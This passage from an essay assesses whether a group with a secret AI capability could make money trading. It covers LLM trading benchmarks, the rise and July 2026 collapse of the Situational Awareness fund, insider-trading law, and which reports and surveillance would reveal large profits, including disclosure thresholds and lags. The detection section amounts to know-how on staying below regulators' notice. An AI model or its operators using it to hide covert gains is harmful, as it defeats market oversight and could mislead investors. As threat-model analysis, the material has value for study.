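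*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model divided an imaginary portfolio between cash and fifteen large American stocks and funds, and the simulation assumed that its trades did not move prices. All 21 made money, from 1.8 percent for a version of Qwen3 to 6.3 percent for GPT-4.1, most likely because the shares on this short list rose. GPT-4.1's Sharpe ratio was 2.64, but the error on a ratio measured over 50 days is about 2.2. Because the models traded the same shares on the same days, the test measures the differences between them somewhat more precisely, but it still cannot establish that any of them had an edge.

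The same models also traded on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a ceasefire or a rise in interest rates. A contract's price reflects the crowd's estimate of the event's probability, so a better forecaster than the crowd should make money. Of the 21 models, 17 lost money. The results ranged from a gain of 20.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to a loss of 57.6 percent for Qwen3. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which was among the best on stocks, lost 54.8 percent. The test covered only ten markets over ten weeks, so a few unlucky events could account for much of this. Still, the results show no sign that the general-purpose models of 2025 could reliably beat the people betting on Polymarket.

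Yu and colleagues argue that the models were not merely guessing. They recalculated the returns with each decision delayed by several days, reasoning that a delay would not matter if the decisions were random. Longer delays reduced returns by about 2 percent on Polymarket, but a two-day delay slightly improved them on stocks. The models evidently responded to current information, but most of them still lost money on Polymarket.

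Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, report two months of live results from Agent Market Arena, which tests four agent designs on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. Their best Tesla result was a gain of 40.8 percent, from a design called InvestorAgent running on GPT-4.1, while holding Tesla gained 46.9 percent. They count this as beating the market because the agent's returns were steadier, giving it a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 compared with 6.00 for holding the stock. After two months, each ratio has an error of about 2.4. On BioMarin, the same design made 3.8 percent with GPT-4.1 and lost 13.9 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the shares fell by 6.9 percent. The benchmark is useful as a running record, but two months of trading in four assets can't separate skill from luck.

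### Ninety-one runs on three markets

The most careful test so far is rta-bench-1, the benchmark that Wang built to avoid these errors. It replays three periods of the American stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the bear market of 2022, and a rising market from January to November 2026. Each agent starts with an imaginary $100,000 and makes decisions once every five trading days. It may hold shares in up to ten of 56 companies but may not borrow or sell short. The agent sees each headline only after the minute it was published, orders go through at the next market opening, and the simulation charges trading costs, including price impact. Each model trades through every period with the companies' names and the dates hidden, and most also trade with the real names and dates.

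Wang ran six models 91 times in total. The table shows their average returns with names hidden, alongside those of a simple trend-following rule and the index fund.

| | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
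| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

In 2022 the index fund lost money. All six agents did better, and two made a small gain, mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash. In 2026 they still kept about 43 percent in cash on average, which reduced their returns as the market rose. In 2020 they sold near the bottom, going from 69 percent of their money in shares at the February peak to 14 percent at the March low. They had only 42 percent in shares at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

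None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the market and to three styles accounted for 78 percent of the return. A single run is a weak test, because an agent would have needed an alpha of roughly 14 percent a year to stand out from chance. The average alpha over all runs is much more informative, and it was minus 2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from minus 4.7 to plus 0.1. As a group, these models very probably had no useful edge.

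The individual trades lead to the same conclusion. Wang compared the agents' 9,101 purchases and sales with trades in a random company from the same industry on the same day. The agents did better than 54 percent of these random choices, while an agent without skill would average 50 percent. The shares they sold beat the index fund by 0.32 percent over the next week.

All five models that traded regularly preferred shares with favourable headlines, but these headlines had almost no relation to the next week's returns. When Wang removed the headlines or attached them to the wrong companies, two of the models earned about as much as before. In 2026, shares moved by an average of 0.4 percent in the first hour after news about earnings or company forecasts, and the remaining movement was too small to measure after costs.

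This is compatible with the GPT-4 result because the two studies mostly examined different shares. Lopez-Lira and Tang found the drift mainly among small companies, while Wang tested only very large ones. Wang also found a trace of the same effect. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of the tone of each day's headlines predicted the next day's returns slightly but significantly. Trading on them would have meant replacing 82 percent of the best-rated shares every day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase or sale would have eliminated the gain.

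The agents were much better at following instructions than at finding ways to beat the market. A single rule to hold at least 30 percent cash in uncertain or falling markets cut GPT-5.6 Luna's shareholdings by 30 percentage points in every comparison. In a separate study, Wang let three models borrow up to the amount of their own capital, and none did. A group with its own good trading signal could probably use such agents to carry out its trades, but it would have to decide how large each trade should be.

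### Whether a stronger system would do better

The six models were small or mid-sized and worked from public prices and headlines, with no tools or lasting memory. Their failure does not establish what the strongest released models could do, much less an unreleased one, and the evidence on whether better models trade better is mixed.

Lopez-Lira and Tang found that the drift strategy did clearly better with larger models. It lost money with early models such as GPT-2, but its Sharpe ratio was 1.66 with GPT-3.5 and 2.97 with GPT-4. GPT-4 gained most on reports of share dealings by company insiders and on presentations at healthcare conferences, where prices adjusted slowly. For earnings and clinical trial results, the first price reaction left nothing to exploit. These results suggest that the profit comes from news other investors interpret poorly, and that a more capable system would find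 more of it. Their theoretical model also implies that the profit depends on the gap between the system's reading and the market price. That gap closes as others adopt equally good systems, so keeping a capability secret would keep it open for longer.

In LiveTradeBench, by contrast, a model's rank on a popular chatbot leaderboard had almost no correlation with its stock returns (0.05), and higher-ranked models tended to lose more on Polymarket. The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because fifty days of trading can reveal only very large differences in skill, and LiveTradeBench's 21 models were all fairly capable, while the headline study's ranged from 2018 models to GPT-4. Neither study shows how models more capable than those it tested would perform.

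The largest possible gain is in the first reaction, which was worth nine times as much per day as the drift. A trader could capture some of it without inside information by predicting the news before it came out. Under the earlier rule that profit grows with the cube of the edge, a system that predicted a third of the first reaction would have three times the edge of the GPT-4 strategy and about 27 times its profit. None of these studies shows an AI system doing this, and the losses on Polymarket are weak evidence that the models of 2025 could not.

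The published record is also biased toward negative results, and no benchmark can correct for this. Anyone with a profitable trading system has a strong reason to keep it secret, as Renaissance did with Medallion, while a researcher who finds no excess returns loses nothing by publishing. The studies are therefore good evidence that ordinary use of a public model won't beat the market, but much weaker evidence that no private system does.

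### DeepMind's trading project

DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, is the best-known example of an AI company whose insiders tried to trade. According to Reuters, more than 20 people worked on its trading project, and DeepMind held talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. The system had some wins in simulation, but the effort "fizzled out". Sebastian Mallaby, biographer of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, writes that the project never made money and that DeepMind disbanded it because Google was wary of it.

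Neither account describes a profit, but they have different implications. If the project ended because it no longer looked promising, it was one of many strategies that did well only in simulation. If it ended because Google was wary, we can infer little about what the system could have earned with more time. The obstacle would then have been one particular to insiders, who need their owner's permission to trade with its money and name. Google had a very profitable business to protect, so trading income would presumably have had to be very large to justify any risk to it. A private group would not need that permission, but it would have to work without DeepMind's staff and computers.

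## Trading on advance knowledge of AI progress

A group with a secret AI capability knows something about the future of AI that investors don't, and it can trade on that knowledge even if its system is bad at picking shares. In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, Hirshleifer (1971) pointed out that an important invention changes the prices of many other things, so an inventor who foresees those changes can buy what will rise and sell what will fall before anyone else knows the reason.

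His example was Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and then spent years in court trying, with little success, to make people pay for it. The gin made cleaning cotton far cheaper. Whitney could have used that knowledge to speculate in cotton, in land that could grow it, and in sites along the routes it would take to market. Such profits can exceed what an inventor gets from selling the invention, because an invention also shifts wealth from some owners to others. If an AI system moves $10 billion of business from one set of companies to another, the net gain to the economy may be small, but the share prices of both sets move, and a speculator can profit from both.

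Hirshleifer also noted that an inventor who has taken a position wants the news to spread. Piecework and trading signals stop paying when rivals catch up, whereas a bet on AI progress pays only once the public learns of it. A group could therefore earn money in other ways during its lead and hold a position that pays when the lead ends. But it needs capital for the position, and it has to be right about which prices will move, in which direction and by when.

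### Which prices move, and which way

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models and had apparently cost much less to build. A week later, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, fell 17 percent in a day, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion. Someone who knew about R1 in advance and sold short Nvidia shares worth twice her capital would have gained 34 percent on that capital.

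The size of the market would hardly have limited her. Under the earlier formula for the most profitable order, a trader who expects a fall of only 3 percent in a share with 3 percent daily volatility should trade 44 percent of the share's daily volume. For Nvidia, that is billions of dollars, which is more than a small group would have.

The direction of Nvidia's share price was less certain than it looks in hindsight. Cheaper AI might lead developers to buy fewer chips, or it might attract so many users that developers buy more. The shares passed their January high in June 2025, so a trader who kept her short position for six months would have lost money. DeepSeek's R1 had been free to download for a week before the shares fell, so a trader who knew the release date still would not have known when the price would move.

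In February 2026, shares in legal, data and software companies fell in response to plug-ins that Anthropic had released to set up its office assistant, Claude Cowork, for work in law, sales and finance. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost about 16 percent in a day. The plug-ins added little new capability, since they consisted largely of written instructions and connections to other programs, for a model already on sale. A trader who followed only what AI systems could do would have had no reason to sell that week rather than a month earlier.

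*Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2024) argues that people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer soon or to kill them. Either belief should raise long-term interest rates, which lowers the price of existing bonds. But *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term American bond yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. A trader who relied on the theory and sold bonds before each release would probably have lost money. The sample covers only two years of releases, and the theory may still be right about what happens once most investors expect transformative AI.

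Even the company that makes an advance may not gain from the news. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* relates that in November 2026 a researcher at Anthropic said Claude had helped him prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic's shares then fell.

The right trade also depends on how long the trader can hold it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, expects self-improving AI to leave more than 400 of the S&P 500 companies worth little, and bonds, property and gold to collapse, according to NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa*. He includes Nvidia because AI would erode its advantage in chip design, but he thinks that in the near term it could sell more chips than Wall Street expects. His forecast is therefore a reason to buy Nvidia this year and short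 it later.

These uncertainties greatly reduce what a secret is worth. Suppose a group is sure that a new system is coming, but thinks a certain share has a 60 percent chance of falling 15 percent on the news and a 40 percent chance of rising 10 percent. The bet size that maximizes growth is 3.3 times the group's capital, and the typical gain is about 8 percent per event. If the group were 90 percent sure of the direction, the best size would be 8.3 times its capital and the typical gain about 73 percent. Knowing about AI makes the group surer of the event, but maybe not much surer of how investors will react.

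### Situational Awareness, from an essay to $45 billion

Aschenbrenner made the largest known bet on foresight about AI. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. He says he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for feedback. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI was improving fast enough to reach human level soon and that only a few hundred people had noticed. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, describes how he used the essay to launch a hedge fund of the same name, with money from the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. He had never managed a fund before. One AI governance expert told Goldman that the essay clearly stated what was already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories.

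The fund bought shares in companies that would supply the AI boom, such as chip makers, data centre operators and power companies, and shorted companies that AI might displace. When an investor asked Aschenbrenner why he had not started a venture capital fund, he answered that AI would affect the economy so much that only the world's most liquid markets would let him profit from it fully.

The fund began in November 2024 with a little over $100 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a mocking but detailed account of the fund's latest letter to investors. Within three months, it lost money in the sell-off that followed DeepSeek's release, as Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn* reports. An adviser to the fund told Goldman that the fund had already been tracking DeepSeek, judged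 that investors were overreacting, and bought more. The shares recovered, and the fund's reputation grew.

The table shows the value over time of $100 invested in the fund at the start of 2025. It combines Hedgeweek's figures for 2025 and the first five months of 2026 with the fund's reported 439 percent return for the first half of 2026 and its later losses. The returns for June and for August and September are calculated from the others.

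| Period | Return after fees | Value of $100 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 200% | $300 |
| January to May 2026 | about 270% | $1,110 |
| June 2026 | about 46% | $1,620 |
| July 2026 | −67% | $530 |
| August and September 2026 | about 6% | $570 |

An investor who joined Situational Awareness at the start had more than five times her original investment in September 2026, even after the July loss, but one who joined at the beginning of June had lost about half. AI World calculates that a fund tracking semiconductor shares roughly doubled between January 2025 and the end of July 2026, so Situational Awareness did better than simply holding chip shares, but took far more risk.

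Some of the fund's gains probably came from foresight. It bought the Korean memory chip maker SK Hynix in late 2024, and the shares rose sixteenfold before losing almost two thirds of their value. It also invested in Anthropic in February 2025, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and Freedom Bunker reports that the stake was worth 14.8 times as much at Anthropic's IPO price. Other gains owed more to luck. The fund's $459 million of Intel options looked prescient after the American government and Nvidia bought stakes in Intel, but a forecast of AI progress would not have predicted those purchases. Nearly all the positions also depended on the same boom, so the record amounts to a few successful bets rather than dozens of independent ones.

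Very few people ran the fund. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* cites CNBC's count of eight employees, four of them on the investment side. Reuters put the staff at about 20 in a report that CNA carried as *Citadel buys most of Situational's stock holdings after AI share rout*. The fund's peak size is usually given as $45 billion, but that may not all have been its own capital. The press reported in July that the fund had lost 67 percent and had $10 billion left, so it must have started the month with about $30 billion. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, from a German investment site, says that the $45 billion included loans and private holdings. Freedom Bunker, working from the letter, puts the fund at around $40 billion.

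### The collapse in July 2026

Accounts of how much the fund had borrowed also differ. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) repeats the Wall Street Journal's report that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. According to the fund's own letter, as summarised in Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*, in early July it held long positions worth 1.6 times its capital and short positions equal to its capital, for a total of 2.6 times. The ratio would be higher if measured only against the capital left after private investments, which might explain part of the gap.

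Even the lower figures are enough to explain the loss. For example, if the long positions fell by 30 percent and the shares sold short rose by 19 percent, the fund would have lost 48 percent of its capital on the long positions and 19 percent on the short ones, or 67 percent in all.

The short positions gave the fund less protection than they should have in a falling market. It had sold short Micron, an American memory maker, which fell about 30 percent, but SK Hynix and its Japanese counterpart Kioxia, which the fund owned, fell between 55 and 65 percent. Each dollar short in Micron therefore offset only about half the loss on a dollar invested in the other two. Some of the software and outsourcing companies the fund had bet against also rose by as much as 50 percent. AI World finds that between 23 and 31 July software shares gained 10 percent and semiconductor shares lost nearly 7 percent.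 A fund with 1.6 times its capital in the average chip share and an equal short position in the average software share would have lost about 21 percent in those six sessions.

The fund's fame made matters worse. Traders followed its regulatory filings closely, and the trading platform Autopilot let users copy its disclosed positions. In May, shares in T1 Energy, a solar equipment maker, rose more than 20 percent in a day after investors learned that the fund owned some. In July, according to Roytburg, rivals worked out the fund's holdings and shorted them, expecting that it would soon have to sell. As prices fell, its banks demanded more collateral. It sold shares to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further. In a letter quoted in Financial Express' *'Very expensive scars'*, Aschenbrenner called this "essentially similar to a bank run".

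By 22 July the fund was down 31 percent for the month before fees. It tried to raise cash by selling private holdings, including $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares, but the deal fell through. Overnight on 29 July it negotiated with two larger hedge funds, Citadel and Millennium, and sold about $16 billion of listed shares to Citadel at more than 10 percent below the market price, a discount of roughly $1.6 billion. The sale repaid its lenders and closed its short positions, leaving it with about $10 billion, including its whole Anthropic stake. Days before the sale, it had reported its 439 percent gain and asked investors for new money by 1 August.

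Some of the shares the fund had sold rebounded almost at once. The Decoder points out that AI companies were still building data centres on the scale Aschenbrenner had predicted, but that investors had begun to doubt the spending would pay off. He lost two thirds of the fund in a month even though his prediction about the building was right. In his letter, he argues that the July crash had no fundamental trigger. Freedom Bunker says the crash was foreseeable because the cost of financing such positions had jumped in mid-June, a sign that too many funds had borrowed to buy the same shares. If either account is right, a better forecast of AI progress would not have helped, because the crash was caused by how other investors had financed their positions.

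### Since the collapse

The fund started buying again in September, this time without loans. According to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*, the fund's filing for the end of that month lists $441 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, along with smaller holdings in similar companies and options on memory and power companies. In October, SharonAI's shares fell 58 percent and those of IREN, another of the fund's holdings, fell 41 percent. The filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned them then.

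NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* reports several causes for the October fall, including worry about debt and about political resistance to data centres. Investors also feared that AI development would slow down, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman made comments to that effect in September. This is a particular hazard for anyone who bets on AI progress, because more capable and alarming systems strengthen the case for restricting them. A trader who foresees the progress may not anticipate the restrictions that follow from it. Aschenbrenner gives a 10 percent chance that governments shut AI down after a catastrophe, in which case he thinks shares could fall 80 percent. He also argues that milder regulation would help his investments, because even a slower pace would exceed what the market expects, though fear of a slowdown seems to have hurt them in October.

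In late November the fund told investors that it had lost 65 percent in the third quarter but was up 88.5 percent for the year to September, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint, *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*. Those figures don't include the October fall. Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* reports that Aschenbrenner is hiring a chief risk officer and expects the fund to borrow and sell short again eventually, but less than before. He has also discussed a relaunch with banks and investors. Anthropic makes up about half of the fund's remaining $10 billion, according to *65 Prozent Verlust*. It listed its shares at $83 on 19 November. Within a week they traded as high as $115 and as low as $74, and they closed at $91.88 on 27 November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*.

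The November letter moved the price of at least one stock. It recommended SharonAI, whose shares rose by more than 50 percent after the letter began to circulate widely. This illustrates Hirshleifer's point about publicity, since the fund had disclosed a large stake in the company. The letter had this effect because investors know Aschenbrenner's name. An anonymous group would have to show people convincing evidence to get a similar effect, and that evidence might well be the capability itself.

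### What a real secret would have changed

Situational Awareness relied on public forecasts about AI, its reputation and borrowed money. Nothing on record suggests that it had a secret AI capability, and it used well-known models in its work. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what such a capability would earn. However, anyone who held the same positions with the same loans would also have lost money in July, whatever they knew about AI.

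A secret group would have had some advantages. It could know what a system does before anyone outside has seen it, and if it controlled the release, it could choose the date. Rivals would also find it harder to attack, because they would not know whose positions to bet against. But it would still have to keep its positions until the news came out. The fund's memory shares halved in a month, and a fall that large wipes out any investor who holds more than twice their capital in such shares without effective hedges. A group can avoid margin calls by buying options and paying for them in full, as the fund did after July. But options expire, and a group that correctly predicts an advance but expects it three months too soon may lose everything it paid for them.

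Without much borrowing, this route depends heavily on starting capital. SK Hynix, probably one of the best large-company trades on AI progress, took about eighteen months to rise sixteenfold. By selling at the top, a private group could have turned $10,000 into $160,000, and insiders could have turned $10 million into $160 million. Situational Awareness reached tens of billions because wealthy people invested at the start and more joined as it succeeded. They invested because its founder had published what he believed. A group that wants to hide what it knows can't raise money that way.

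### When such trading is lawful

American law generally forbids trading on important information that others lack only if the trader obtained or used it in breach of a duty, for example to an employer or to a company's shareholders. A private group that builds a better AI system and sells Nvidia short owes no such duty to Nvidia's shareholders and has taken the information from nobody. *Substitutes for Insider Trading* (Ayres and Bankman, 2001) examines firms that use knowledge of their own plans to trade shares in competitors, suppliers and customers, and concludes that the law generally allows it. An AI company could therefore bet against the software companies its next product will hurt, as long as it had not promised anyone that it wouldn't and did not use its partners' confidential information. European law is stricter in principle, because it can apply to anyone who knowingly holds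 inside information, however they obtained it.

An employee who makes the same trade for herself is in a different position, because the information belongs to her employer. She can be liable even if she trades in another company's shares, as *SEC v. Panuwat* showed. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options on Incyte, a similar company that had no part in the deal. Incyte's shares rose on the news and he made about $107,000. Medivation's rules barred staff from using its secrets to trade in other companies, and in 2024 a jury found him liable for insider trading. A researcher could face a similar case if she sells software companies' shares short knowing that her laboratory is about to release a system that will hurt them.

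An investor who only has close contacts at a laboratory falls between these two. Aschenbrenner's wife is chief of staff to Amodei. The November letter says that the couple never discuss confidential company information and that the fund's trades in Anthropic now need advance approval. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has subpoenaed the fund's main lenders about its borrowing and the timing of the July trades. *US SEC subpoenas Wall Street lenders over Situational Awareness meltdown, source says*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, says that such requests do not mean that any firm is a target.

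Prediction markets also give staff at AI companies a simpler way to bet on what they know, with contracts on when a company will release a model or which laboratory will lead a ranking. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the person or describe the bets. Observers have pointed to new accounts that bet correctly shortly before OpenAI launches, but the timing alone doesn't show who placed the bets.

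These contracts are too small for a group trying to raise a lot of money. They pay out on a fixed date according to whether the event happened, so the bettor avoids the main weakness of betting on shares, which is having to guess how investors will react. But the amounts on offer are tiny compared with daily trading in a large company's shares, and a few large bets on an unlikely release date quickly move the price, so anyone watching can see that somebody may have advance knowledge.

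## How large trading profits are noticed

When a trader makes large profits, for example from well-timed bets on a model release, outsiders might work out that someone is making a lot of money, how the strategy works, or that an AI system unknown to the public is behind it. Evidence for one of these conclusions is usually poor evidence for the next, and different people have the evidence for each.

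### What brokers, regulators and the public see

A broker has to check who its customers are before they trade, and from then on it sees their orders, balances and profits. It would therefore see a private group turn $10,000 into $900,000 in a year, though a broker with millions of customers has little reason to ask about an account of that size. The tax authority also learns of the profit some months after the year ends.

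American regulators can also see every order in listed shares and options, because brokers and exchanges report them to a database called the consolidated audit trail by the following morning. In February 2025 the SEC, the American securities regulator, stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers, but a code still links each customer's orders at different brokers.

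The SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011) requires traders to identify themselves if they trade 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. According to Charles Schwab, they receive an identification number that they must give to their brokers. Purchases and sales both count, so a group that replaced its whole portfolio every day would reach the monthly dollar threshold with about $5 million of capital. Insiders starting with $10 million would reach it in their first month, while the private group would first have to multiply its stake almost five hundredfold. In the earlier example of a 0.5 percent edge, the orders total $2.8 billion a day, which is 140 times the daily threshold.

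A group that borrows to trade reveals more to its prime broker, which checks its positions, loans and collateral every day because the broker could lose money if the trades go badly. The broker's information can still be incomplete. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, its banks knew little about one another's loans to it, and the SEC accused the firm of misleading them about the size of its positions.

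Futures brokers send the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, a daily list of customers with large positions. For crude oil, a large position is at least 350 contracts, or 350,000 barrels. The CFTC publishes only weekly totals for each type of trader. It caps speculators' positions in 25 physical commodities, while the exchanges set their own limits for most financial futures.

Advisers to private funds also file a confidential report, Form PF, once they manage $150 million. The agencies responsible have proposed raising this threshold to $1 billion. They estimate that nearly half of current filers would no longer have to file, while the rest would still account for over 90 percent of private funds' gross assets (reported in Orrick, 2026).

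The main reports that name a trader or describe its positions are these.

| Report | Threshold | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US large-trader form | $20 million a day or $200 million a month | SEC and the trader's brokers | Within 10 days |
| US futures positions | Varies by contract | CFTC; public sees weekly totals | Next business day |
| US quarterly holdings (Form 13F) | $100 million of listed shares and similar securities | Public | 45 days after the quarter ends |
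| US ownership of one company (Schedule 13D) | More than 5 percent of a class of shares | Public | Five business days |
| US short positions (from 2028) | A monthly average of $10 million or 2.5 percent of the shares, for most companies | SEC; public sees totals | 14 days after the month ends |
| EU short positions | 0.1 percent of the shares for the regulator, 0.5 percent for the public | Regulator, then public | Next trading day |
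| EU ownership of one company | 5 percent of the votes | Public | About a week |

The $100 million test for Form 13F applies at the end of any month, according to the law firm Cooley. A fund that bought shares in early January might not have to disclose them until mid-May, by which time a group with a four-month lead would have lost it. Anyone who builds a large stake in a single company becomes visible much sooner. Holders of more than 10 percent must also report their trades, according to Paul Hastings' *SEC Reporting Obligations Under Section 13 and Section 16 of the Exchange*, and the company can claim any profit they make by buying and selling within six months.

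Form 13F does not cover short sales. The SEC adopted a rule in October 2023 to fill this gap, but no fund has yet had to comply. Morgan Lewis' *Short Sale Reporting on Form SHO Compliance Date Further Extended to 2028* (2025) reports that the SEC first postponed compliance until January 2026. Industry groups challenged the rule, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court sent it back to the SEC for more economic analysis. The SEC then delayed it again, and the first reports are now due by 14 February 2028, according to JD Supra's *SEC provides two-year extension on short sale reporting and securities lending compliance*. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Further Delays Compliance Dates* (2026) notes that individual reports will stay confidential even then. SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw objected to the latest delay. FindKnowDo's *SEC Delays Compliance for Short Sale and Securities Lending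 Rules* quotes her view that it signaled to firms that they should not bother preparing, because the rules would change.

European rules require short sellers to disclose their positions much faster, and publicly name them once a position reaches 0.5 percent of a company's shares. Britain has legislated to publish anonymous totals instead. European investment firms must also tell regulators, by the end of the next working day, which person or algorithm made each investment decision. An entry naming an algorithm doesn't show how good it is, and a great many firms use algorithms.

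Public filings can hurt a trader even when they reveal nothing about its methods. For example, rivals worked out Situational Awareness's holdings and shorted them.

### The strategy Jane Street tried to keep out of court

In April 2024 Jane Street sued two of its former traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, and the hedge fund firm they had left to join, Millennium, accusing them of stealing an "immensely valuable" trading strategy. Jane Street had never sued former employees before, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Accuses Millennium, Ex-Traders of Stealing Strategy* (2024), and it blacked out most of its description of the strategy.

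The secrecy ended after a week, at the first hearing. Jane Street's lawyer said there that even naming the country involved would lead others to dissect the strategy. Defence lawyers then accidentally revealed that it traded options in India, as Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024) relates. The hearing also revealed that the strategy had made $1 billion in 2023. Outsiders now knew the market and the profit, but little about the method. In December much of the evidence was still heavily redacted, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jane Street Says Ex-Trader Mocked ‘Dumb’ Millennium Strategies* (2024). The parties settled that month on undisclosed terms, Claims Journal (2024) reports.

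Jane Street became suspicious when its profit from the strategy fell by half in March 2024, soon after the traders left. Bloomberg's *Millennium Slams Jane Street ‘Gamesmanship’ in Secrets Case* (2024) quotes the firm's claim that only a competitor using the same strategy could explain the drop. Established traders watch their profits closely, so they may be the first to notice a strong new rival, perhaps within weeks.

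But Jane Street may have drawn the wrong conclusion. It claimed to have lost more than $150 million in February and March. Schadewald replied that his team at Millennium had made about $4 million by mid-April, and that Jane Street took extreme risks, which could explain the loss. A competitor's trades move prices, so it can destroy more profit than it earns, but a ratio of almost forty to one is hard to believe. The defendants later said that Jane Street's India options team had record results in the months after the two men left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024).

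If one of the world's most sophisticated trading firms could misread a fall in its profits, a firm losing money to a secret AI system might well do the same. It would look for a familiar cause, such as a departed employee or a change in the market.

### India's order against Jane Street

India's securities regulator, SEBI, saw press reports of the hearing and formally began examining Jane Street that April. In July 2025 it barred the firm from Indian markets, accusing it of manipulating a share index. *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (National Stock Exchange of India, 2025) puts the firm's net trading profit from January 2023 to March 2025 at 365 billion rupees, or about $4.2 billion. If $1 billion of that came in 2023, more than $3 billion came in the next fifteen months. That fits the defendants' account of record results better than Jane Street's claim of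 a stolen strategy, although SEBI's total may include other trading.

A rival, the exchange and the regulator had also noticed well before the lawsuit, all within a year of the start of the period SEBI later examined. Mayank Bansal, president of a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates, says he saw "coordinated distortions" in July 2023 and later tipped off SEBI, according to Business Today's *It was like real estate at Rs100* (2025). Reuters found that SEBI had detected abnormal patterns itself and opened an informal inquiry in the second half of 2023. A surveillance alert prompted the exchange to begin supplying data that November. The order came at least a year and a half later.

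SEBI had the data it needed, but the volume and complexity of the trades made them hard to interpret, and SEBI said Jane Street's use of companies in several countries made this harder. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* reports that two reviews late in 2024, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, found no proof of manipulation and advised against going further. Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* reports Jane Street's lawyer's argument that a complaint from a hedge fund in the Emirates persuaded SEBI to look again. A new team took about two months to reach the opposite conclusion from the earlier reviews.

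That team used profits to choose which days to examine. It ranked Jane Street's days by profit from options on an index of bank shares, took the top 30, and kept mostly those on which options expired. Then it reconstructed the trading minute by minute. On the most profitable day, 17 January 2024, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees (over $500 million) of bank shares and futures in the morning. This supported the index while the firm built up bearish options positions 7.3 times as large. In the afternoon it sold the shares and futures, and the index fell. The firm lost money on the shares but made far more on the options.

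Jane Street stood out that morning because it made between 15 and 25 percent of all purchases in nearly every one of these shares. In Kotak Mahindra Bank, it made 23 percent, while the next largest buyer made 8 percent. A trader who needs to move prices has to trade in such noticeable volumes, but one who only forecasts them would try to keep its orders small. Its records would show what it bought and when, but not why it expected the price to rise.

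Jane Street still disputes SEBI's account of the trades and says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage, which means profiting from differences between the price of an index and the prices of the shares in it. It put the alleged unlawful gains, about $570 million according to Fortune (2025), in escrow and regained the right to trade. In October 2026 a tribunal was still considering which documents SEBI must hand over, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. The disputed gains are only about 13 percent of the total profit. SEBI wrote that trading profits are not in themselves a sign of illegality and that it based its findings on the trading patterns. A regulator that takes this view may have no reason to investigate a very profitable trader whose orders look normal.

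### The Polymarket election trader

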